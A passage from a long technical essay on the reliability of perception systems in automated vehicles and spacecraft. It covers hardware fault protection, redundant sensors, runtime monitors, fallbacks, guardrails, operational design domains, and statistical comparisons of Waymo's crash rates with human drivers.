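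Flips seem to scramble a classifier's answer, whereas its own mistakes tend to confuse similar things, such as a bus and a streetcar. In the Iowa result, 26% of the mistakes caused by flips were safety-critical. If each flip had replaced the label with a random one, the share would have been similar, a little under 30%, because about 30% of the ImageNet test images showed things in the safety-critical groups, such as people and vehicles.

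For a developer with a limited budget, better training will therefore usually prevent more harm than tougher chips. But ISO 26262 still requires a car to meet the hardware limit, however good its detector is.

### What protection achieves and costs

Since every chip in a large fleet needs protection, its price matters a great deal.

| Protection | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | About 90% fewer silent errors, but few of the critical ones (YOLOv1 on the K40) | Typically 8 check bits per 64 bits of data |
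| Range restriction | Removes impossibly large values | A comparison for each value |
| Checksums | Find wrong results of matrix multiplication | Under 1% more arithmetic for large matrices |
| Full duplication | Detects a fault in either copy | Twice the hardware or time |
| Selective duplication and hardening | Brings the Ethos-U55 within the ASIL D limit | 38% or 53% more chip area |
| Triple voting | Corrects a fault in one copy | Three times the hardware or time |
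| Error-supervising network | Catches 91% to 95% of misclassifications due to faults | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters |

Ordinary ECC works well if most memory faults affect a single bit. Schmedding and colleagues cite a field study of DDR4, a recent type of memory, which found that faults affecting several bits were as common as single-bit faults. Stronger codes can correct these, but the researchers consider the overhead prohibitive. Their method stores extra copies of only the most important weights, chosen by a mathematical estimate of how much each weight contributes to the result. Testing every flip is impractical because the weights in Apollo contain about 2.4 billion bits. At 40 runs a second, it would take almost two years to test each flip on a single picture.

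Range restriction targets the worst flips, which produce numbers far outside the normal range. Developers record the highest and lowest values that each layer produces on normal images. In operation, the software replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, so 1.7 × 10³⁸ might become 20. This should help against most of the harmful flips that Qutub and colleagues found. It can't help when a fault turns values into zeros, because zero is nearly always within the range.

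A checksum for matrix multiplication compares two ways of calculating the same sums. Take

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4 6) by the second matrix gives (62 72), and the columns of the result add up to the same numbers. If a flipped bit changes the 50 to 34, the second column adds up to 56 instead of 72, which exposes the error. A similar check on the rows shows where in the column it is. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, checking the columns takes one extra multiplication for every 2,048 in the original calculation.

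With fractional numbers, the two sums rarely match exactly because computers round their results. Developers have to choose how large a difference to accept, trading missed errors against false alarms as they do when setting a detector's confidence threshold. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids this problem for networks that use whole numbers, where the sums must match exactly. False alarms can then come only from a fault in the checking calculation. The method also records which processor made the error, so an operator could replace a chip that is starting to wear out. But checksums can't reveal a bit that flipped in a weight before the multiplication began, since both calculations would use the same wrong weight.

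Duplication catches a wider range of faults. Rech argues that it suits neural networks badly, because most faults don't affect the detections, a car doesn't have time to run everything twice, and doubling the hardware is expensive. Tyagi and colleagues found that replacing all flip-flops with hardened ones added around 60% to the chip's area and still narrowly missed the ASIL D limit. They met the limit by duplicating only the most sensitive blocks, such as the data-flow unit and the weight decoder, and hardening flip-flops in others. The paper's summary puts the extra area at 38%, but its results section gives 53%. Both are well below the 100% for duplicating everything.

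If two copies of a calculation disagree, there has been an error, but the system can't tell which copy is right. With triple voting, three copies do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result, so it can continue without a pause. Each copy needs its own weights in memory, because if all three read the same corrupted weight, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Cano-Páez and colleagues try to avoid most of this expense with a second, much smaller network that checks the scores the main network gives to all the classes. In their example, a flipped bit made a network read a handwritten 5 as a 7. When the image really is a 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The small network learns which scores normally go with each answer and raises an alarm when they don't match. Developers don't have to retrain or change the main network.

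In tests with simulated bit flips in five image classifiers, the fault check raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers. Its alarms were right 88% to 97% of the time, but only because half of the test cases contained a misclassification caused by a fault, while almost none would on the road. A car that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm about every four seconds at the lowest rate and more than once a second at the highest, while a real flip in the Apollo example comes once in eight years. It would be absurd for the car to brake hard at every alarm. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and running the network again, which is reasonable if the car can finish both before it needs the result.

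## Designs that keep a wrong detection from causing harm

To contain a mistake that the detector's network has learned, a vehicle needs another part that works differently from the detector, because repeating the same calculation doesn't help. The obvious candidate is a second detector with a different sensor.

### How much a second detector helps

Suppose a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one each miss one object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either of them reports the object. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is

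0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both at once. The chance becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits what extra or better detectors can achieve.

| Detectors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 5% of misses share a cause |
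|---|---|---|
| Two, each missing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, each missing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, each missing 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |

The third detector adds almost nothing here because, by assumption, the shared cause makes it miss too. Reducing the shared misses from 5% to 1% would lower the rate for two detectors to about 1 in 90,000, even if neither became more accurate.

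Causes that make several detectors fail together are easy to overlook. Thick fog scatters both visible light and a lidar's laser light. When two networks are trained on recordings of the same streets, both sets of recordings may lack examples of people in yellow clothing, even if one set contains camera images and the other contains laser scans. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car.

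Weather can link two detectors even if neither has any direct influence on the other. Suppose each misses 1 object in 2,000 in clear air and 1 in 20 in fog, and 1% of objects appear in fog. Each then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss an object is

0.99 × 0.0005² + 0.01 × 0.05² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

which is 25 times the rate that multiplying the two averages would give. Testers therefore have to count how often both detectors miss the same object.

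The difference affects the error budget for a pedestrian stepping into the road. That budget permitted one late detection in about 280 encounters, on the assumption that safeguards prevent 99% of the collisions that would happen with the detector alone. If the safeguard is a second detector that shares 5% of the first one's misses, it catches only about 95% of them, and the limit tightens to one late detection in about 1,400 encounters.

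### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than one kind of sensor. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shapes in three dimensions, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argues that a camera-only system would stop getting safer before it became much better than a human driver, as Carscoops (2026) reports. One of his examples is a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar could detect a pedestrian while the cameras showed almost nothing.

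Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has made several arguments for cameras. In 2019 he called lidar expensive and unnecessary, according to Fortune (2025). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him later explaining that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people drive with eyes and a brain. In August 2025 he said that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict one another, Futurism reports.

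The cost argument has weakened, since Waymo (2026) says lidar has become much cheaper over the last five years. The comparison with human eyes shows at most that cameras could be enough for human-level driving, and people crash in fog and glare. Musk's question about what happens when sensors disagree is harder to dismiss. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for every false alarm from both, while a car that waits for them to agree won't brake for an obstacle that either one misses.

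A car can do better than either fixed rule by taking the conditions into account. In an invented example, one moment in 10,000 has an obstacle in the car's path. Radar detects 99% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 empty moments. The camera misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear air and half of them in thick dust, and has no false alarms. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the odds that it exists are

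clear air: 0.0001 × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

thick dust: 0.0001 × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The probability is about 0.01% in clear air and nearly 5% in dust. With a braking threshold of 1%, the car should follow the camera in clear air and the radar in dust. This works only if the car can detect when dust is blinding its camera.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise, can detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla added software for this when it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions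 in Tesla's records, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, a software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, but the request doesn't describe the document's contents. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

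These findings support Waymo's argument about poor visibility, but they don't measure how much safer lidar or radar would have made the same cars. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to supply month by month. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Waymo's 200 million miles come from cars with all three kinds of sensor, so they can't show how those cars would have done with cameras alone. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that nobody can compare the companies' systems statistically because there are no comparable safety measures.

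Extra sensors also don't prevent mistakes that a car makes after detection. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater had detected the water, and the cars that passed school buses had often stopped for them first.

### Checks that ignore the label

Software can keep a car from hitting an object without identifying it. It can take distance measurements straight from lidar or radar, remove those that belong to the road surface, and mark the space that the car will occupy over the next few seconds. If enough of the remaining measurements fall inside that space, the car brakes. The check works equally well for a pedestrian, a fallen sofa or an overturned lorry, even if the training data had no class for the object. It would probably have stopped the Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix after its software rated the pole as unlikely to do much damage.

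In Tempe, a check limited to objects already in the lane would have reacted only about 1.5 seconds before impact. To react earlier, it would also have had to predict the pedestrian's movement. It could have done this without identifying what she was, by extending a straight line through her past positions.

Steam, heavy spray and a drifting plastic bag can all produce measurements that look like a solid object, so a designer has to choose how many measurements justify braking. Requiring more measurements reduces false alarms but makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle. The check also can't detect hazards that don't stick up from the road, such as deep water or a hole.

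Distance rules take the same idea further. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, defines how far a car must stay behind the vehicle in front. The rule assumes the worst plausible case, in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

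d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking it will then apply at least, and b_max is the hardest braking of the vehicle in front.

Take two cars that are both travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

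d = 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25 ≈ 23 m

That is a gap of about 1.7 seconds. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to about 14 metres. The formula is exact, but whether the distance is safe depends on assumptions about brakes, tyres and other drivers. Very cautious values would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep moving into them.

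RSS needs the position and speed of the vehicle in front, but not its class label. If the detector places that vehicle four metres too far away, the car will follow four metres too closely while appearing to obey the rule. If the detector misses the vehicle, the car cannot apply the rule to it. A distance rule therefore protects against bad planning and some wrong labels, but protecting against misses requires a separate source of measurements.

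Waymo runs a separate AI-based layer that checks every path its main driving software proposes and blocks those that break physical limits or traffic law, or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but doesn't say whether it has its own perception or how often it blocks a path. If both systems use the same description of the street, the layer can't detect that a path would hit a pedestrian missing from that description.

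### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor checks whether a network's output can be trusted, unlike distance rules, which check what the car is about to do. Many monitors use the values passed between the network's layers, because unusual images or faults often produce unusual values.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a monitor of this kind for three object detectors and two image classifiers. It works in four steps:

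- For each layer, add up the values in each feature map, a grid that records where in the image a certain pattern occurs.
- Sort the sums and keep 11 markers: the lowest, the highest and nine evenly spaced between them.
- Compare the markers with the lowest and highest values recorded on normal images.
- Pass the differences to a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

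A flipped memory bit usually makes a few values enormous, while noise or blur shifts many values slightly. The markers reveal both patterns. When the detector YOLOv3 ran on everyday photographs, the monitor caught 98.4% of the faults that changed the detections, and 96.1% of its alarms were correct. With two markers instead of 825, those figures were 96.7% and 93.4%. The fastest version added 0.3% to the network's running time.

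Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms over a whole drive. When a given type of fault was absent, the monitor correctly ruled it out in 99.6% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the network. If the remaining 0.2% to 0.4% were false alarms during a drive, a car processing ten images a second would have 72 to 144 false alarms an hour for each type of fault. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would filter out isolated false alarms, but not the long run of them that a strange-looking street can cause.

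Geissler and colleagues also tested the monitor only on the kinds of fault it was trained on, which were artificial noise, blur, low contrast and flipped bits. They did not test unfamiliar objects. A network that has never learned to recognise people in yellow may process a picture of one without any unusual values, treating the yellow shape as background. The 98% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to the learned mistakes that matter most on the road.

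Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility is also a runtime monitor, and far more people depend on it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the thresholds Tesla chose. It has also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility changed the number of misses.

After detecting a problem, the monitor also has to trigger a safe response. According to NHTSA's letter, in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which makes the alert easier for a distracted driver to overlook. An alert can't help in a car without a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so the car itself has to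 respond safely when visibility becomes too poor.

### Where a vehicle can go when perception fails

For an automated driving system, doing something safe means reaching a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A stop in a quiet car park carries little risk, but a stop in a live motorway lane can cause the crash it should prevent. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

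30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 45 + 75 = 120 m

In fog with 60 metres of visibility, that driver has only 15 metres left for braking and hits the stopped car at about 97 km/h. The fog that blinds the car's cameras also makes stopping in the lane more dangerous, so one cause can make both perception and the fallback fail.

It is therefore often better to keep driving slowly to a nearby hard shoulder or exit. If a damaged perception system makes dangerous misses 100 times as often as usual, thirty seconds of driving to the shoulder adds as much risk as 50 minutes of normal driving, which is probably less than the risk of standing in a fast lane. A car can do this only if some of its sensors still work. Electrek (2026) describes a Waymo car with a tree branch stuck on it that its wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. If it had relied on a single camera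 and the branch had blocked it, the car would have had to stop where it was.

Pulling over can do harm as well. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but in this one the car should have stayed still. A car also relies on perception to choose its fallback, and perception may already have failed by then.

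A spacecraft in orbit or on a long cruise has a better fallback than a car. In safe mode, it typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts Earth, and a collision is unlikely while it waits. A lander in descent can't wait, so it needs a fallback that finishes the landing. For example, if its hazard detector stops giving sensible results, it could steer for the safest spot on its onboard map.

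A fallback can also start for the wrong reason. ispace's lander ran out of fuel above the Moon because a protective filter rejected correct readings from its height sensor. Designers have to test protective software as thoroughly as the parts it protects, including when an unusual reading is correct.

### Layered guards for spacecraft

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) adds two layers of protection to a neural network that controls a spacecraft. A watchdog predicts when the network's performance is about to drop, and a guardrail blocks or changes commands that would break a safety limit.

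Some guardrails check a simple limit, such as a minimum angle from the Sun, while others project the spacecraft's motion forward to see whether it will break a limit. If a command is unsafe, a filtering guardrail changes it as little as possible to make it safe. For example, if a satellite must keep its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun and the network commands 40 degrees, the filter would change the command to 45, and the satellite could continue its work.

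A switching guardrail instead takes control away from the network. It may put the satellite into safe mode, which protects it but interrupts the mission, or hand control to a simpler, trusted controller that can complete the task. The handover suits a lander better because it doesn't require the lander to wait.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a network on a small satellite in orbit. The network chose where to point a sensor, which had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun moved close to the target, the network correctly turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor no longer met the pointing requirement. The watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

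Six minutes is a useful warning, but it comes from a single, fairly predictable event. The watchdog had been trained on simulations of similar situations, and its measure of unfamiliarity stayed low throughout. Hobbs and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the watchdog and leave the guardrail's performance to a later paper. They also leave perception out of the framework. A guardrail that keeps a sensor 45 degrees from the Sun needs a correct estimate of the Sun's position, just as RSS needs a correct distance to the car in front.

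In 2019, O'Brien and colleagues tested a much simpler guard on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. When they examined the robot's failures, they found that every collision had occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. They therefore added a safety function, a rule that changes the network's input. If the goal was more than 37.97 inches away, the function gave the network a distance of 37.97 inches instead. They then ran 100,000 new scenarios.

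| Outcome | Network alone | With the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Harmless failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Collision | 5.47% | 0.007% |

Collisions fell from about 5,470 to 7, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a 700-fold reduction. The exact factor is uncertain because only seven collisions remained, but it is certainly in the hundreds. More surprisingly, the robot also succeeded more often. The shorter goal made it wait for the obstacle to pass, and then it usually moved on as far as it could and reached the real goal anyway. O'Brien and colleagues don't expect safety functions to increase success in general.

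The rule worked so well because three numbers fully described the robot's world: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. One of them separated the dangerous cases from the rest almost perfectly, and the new scenarios came from the same ranges as the old ones. No single number identifies the streets on which a detector will miss a pedestrian, but a company can sometimes identify conditions in which its cars do badly and keep the cars out of them.

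### Keeping the car out of trouble

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a car is allowed to drive itself, reduces the number of dangerous encounters without changing the network. Suppose a detector does badly on rainy nights, which account for 2% of a fleet's driving hours but 30% of its expected collisions. The expected collision rate per hour is about 21 times as high on those nights as in the rest of the driving. If the company keeps its cars off the road on rainy nights while its engineers retrain the network, it loses 2% of its driving hours and avoids 30% of the expected collisions.

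A company can also limit speed within an ODD, so that its cars drive in the same places but more slowly. At 30 km/h, a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 50 km/h. Waymo combined speed, place and weather when it kept its cars off faster roads with a higher risk of flooding.

Restricting the ODD still depends on monitors and fallbacks, because the company has to recognise the conditions it has excluded and respond to them safely. A map is enough to identify the type of road, and a clock the time of day, but weather can change during a trip. Waymo (2025) divides winter roads into types that include icy streets, slush, light dustings of snow and well-ploughed roads. If a company allows only some of these, its cars need to tell them apart and end the trip safely if a permitted road turns into an excluded one.

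Tesla, by contrast, claimed in a post that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". NHTSA quotes the post in its letter and asks whether such statements match what the system can do. If a system has no firm limits on where and when it works, the driver has to decide when conditions are too poor to use it. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were performing poorly.

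Restrictions work only against weaknesses that somebody has found and can tie to a place, a time or the weather. A company can keep its cars off flooded roads, for example. But if a network fails to recognise people who wear yellow, the company can't keep its cars away from all of them, so it has to retrain the network, rely on a check that doesn't use labels, or take the cars off the road until one of those fixes works.

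## How developers show that a system is reliable enough

When a company retrains a network that overlooked people in yellow clothing, it has to show that the new version recognises them and that nothing else has got worse. The most direct evidence comes from driving the cars and measuring the harm they cause, but road deaths are so rare that the cars would have to drive an enormous distance.

### How many miles without a death

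Suppose a fleet's cars are involved in deaths at a steady but unknown rate λ per mile. The probability that they drive n miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company that wants to show a lower rate needs

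n = 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a single death. The argument became well known in 2016 through the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. At the death rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

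Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death the required distance rises to about 395 million miles, and after two it rises to 525 million. If the cars are only 20% safer than human drivers, a company needs roughly 4.5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that they are safer.

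By contrast, testing quickly exposes a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

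### Where driverless mileage stands

Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and the company puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 51 million miles a quarter, driving 4.5 billion miles would take 22 years.

Waymo has therefore passed the 250 million mark, but a person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. He died after another car hit him and drove off. The national death rate includes such deaths regardless of who is at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

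The national rate also can't be compared directly with a fleet's rate, because the two are counted differently. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Companies count their crashes the second way, so the human rate must be counted that way too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the figures needed to do this. On ordinary streets in four areas where Waymo operates, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the 271 million miles that Waymo drove.

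The expected number is so small that one or two more or fewer crashes can change the conclusion. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone and does not report them separately. It instead cites simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

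### What the crash comparisons found

Injuries are common enough that researchers can already compare them. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published peer-reviewed comparisons in 2024 and 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, and Waymo summarises the second. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a comparison of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Teoh and colleagues made another comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and have submitted it to a journal.

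| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police reports | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police reports | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
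| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Police reports | 68% fewer crashes (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) |
| Waymo's website, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police reports | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The main difficulty is that companies have had to report even a scratched bumper to NHTSA, while people often don't report a crash at all. Kusano and colleagues raise the human injury figures to account for the unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police for 78% of them. The rest included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but they kept the doubtful cases in Waymo's total, which raises its crash rate.

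The results by crash type are much less certain. A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's cars crashed 32% as often as people.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
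| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The independent study can't confirm that Waymo hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, because a single crash is compatible with anything from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. Waymo's newer figures are much stronger evidence. They show 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human benchmark rate. If the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between about 84% and 97%, allowing for chance variation in the 7 crashes. No outside group has yet repeated the IIHS analysis on as many miles as Waymo's newer figures cover.

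The same calculation for serious injuries, comparing about 3 crashes with 58, gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. The crash count includes only cases that a police report confirms. If Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so the count may rise later.

### Objections and replies

A company that reports on its own safety has an interest in the result. Waymo says anyone can check its work because it uses crash reports required by law and publishes its data. The IIHS study partly supports this, but it still relied on Waymo for mileage, which no national rule requires companies to disclose. Without mileage, Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, which had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method can't show how often a company's cars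 crash.

The human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. Waymo adjusts it to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS uses the whole urban area. If the IIHS injury rates get the same correction for unreported crashes as Waymo's (about 32% go unreported), the two can stand side by side. These are human injury crashes per million miles:

| City | IIHS benchmark, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
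|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the other. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the other one. Waymo's adjustment is fairer in principle, because dense districts have more crashes than suburbs. But much of the San Francisco result depends on it, so sceptics have good reason to examine it first.

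Critics also object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance study partly addresses these objections. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's reductions shrink only from 88% to 86% for property claims and from 92% to 90% for injury claims. Waymo says emergency braking prevents half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would explain a reduction of about 12%.

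However, some drivers of newer cars are still drunk. Waymo has compared its software with an unimpaired, attentive driver only in its collision-avoidance studies, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues consider both the average driver and the good driver legitimate benchmarks, and warn that beating the average does not make a car "safe".

Easier roads may also explain part of the gap. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The main comparisons exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, but 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can correct for this difference. Crashes on slow roads should be less likely to cause injuries,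 so the difference probably improves Waymo's injury figures more than its overall crash rate.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain a drop in airbag deployments.

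Software updates raise the hardest objection, because the rule of three assumes that the death rate stays constant. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that this requires the system and its environment to stay the same, so an update or a new city can break the assumption. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, each version would cover about 51 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for one version would be 3 ÷ 51 million, or 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the national rate.

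Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software, as vehicle safety researchers commonly do, and argues that most of those miles are recent. It uses separate tests to judge each new version before release. Pooling is reasonable if versions differ little, but an August 2025 update made cars drive past school buses, which shows that one release can introduce a new danger.

### How a low crash rate can hide a defect

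The school bus defect barely affects Waymo's crash rate, because the violations caused no reported collisions. Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. If the defect had injured ten children in ten separate crashes, the total would have been 192, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

A crash rate averages over everything the cars do, so rare situations barely affect it. The cars can be much safer than people at intersections, where many injuries happen, but worse than people next to a stopped school bus, where they spend almost none of their time. Construction zones are another example. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 because its cars had entered closed lanes, yet federal data listed no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix.

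Safety engineer Phil Koopman says, according to Infobae, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases and minor incidents. Regulators therefore need incident reports as well as overall rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but the institute also wants better federal monitoring.

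### What replaces mileage in space

A mission usually has one spacecraft and one landing. To show with 95% confidence that a lander crashes less than 1% of the time, engineers would need about 300 successful landings in a row, far more than have ever been made on Mars. They also can't learn from a long series of small accidents the way a robotaxi company can.

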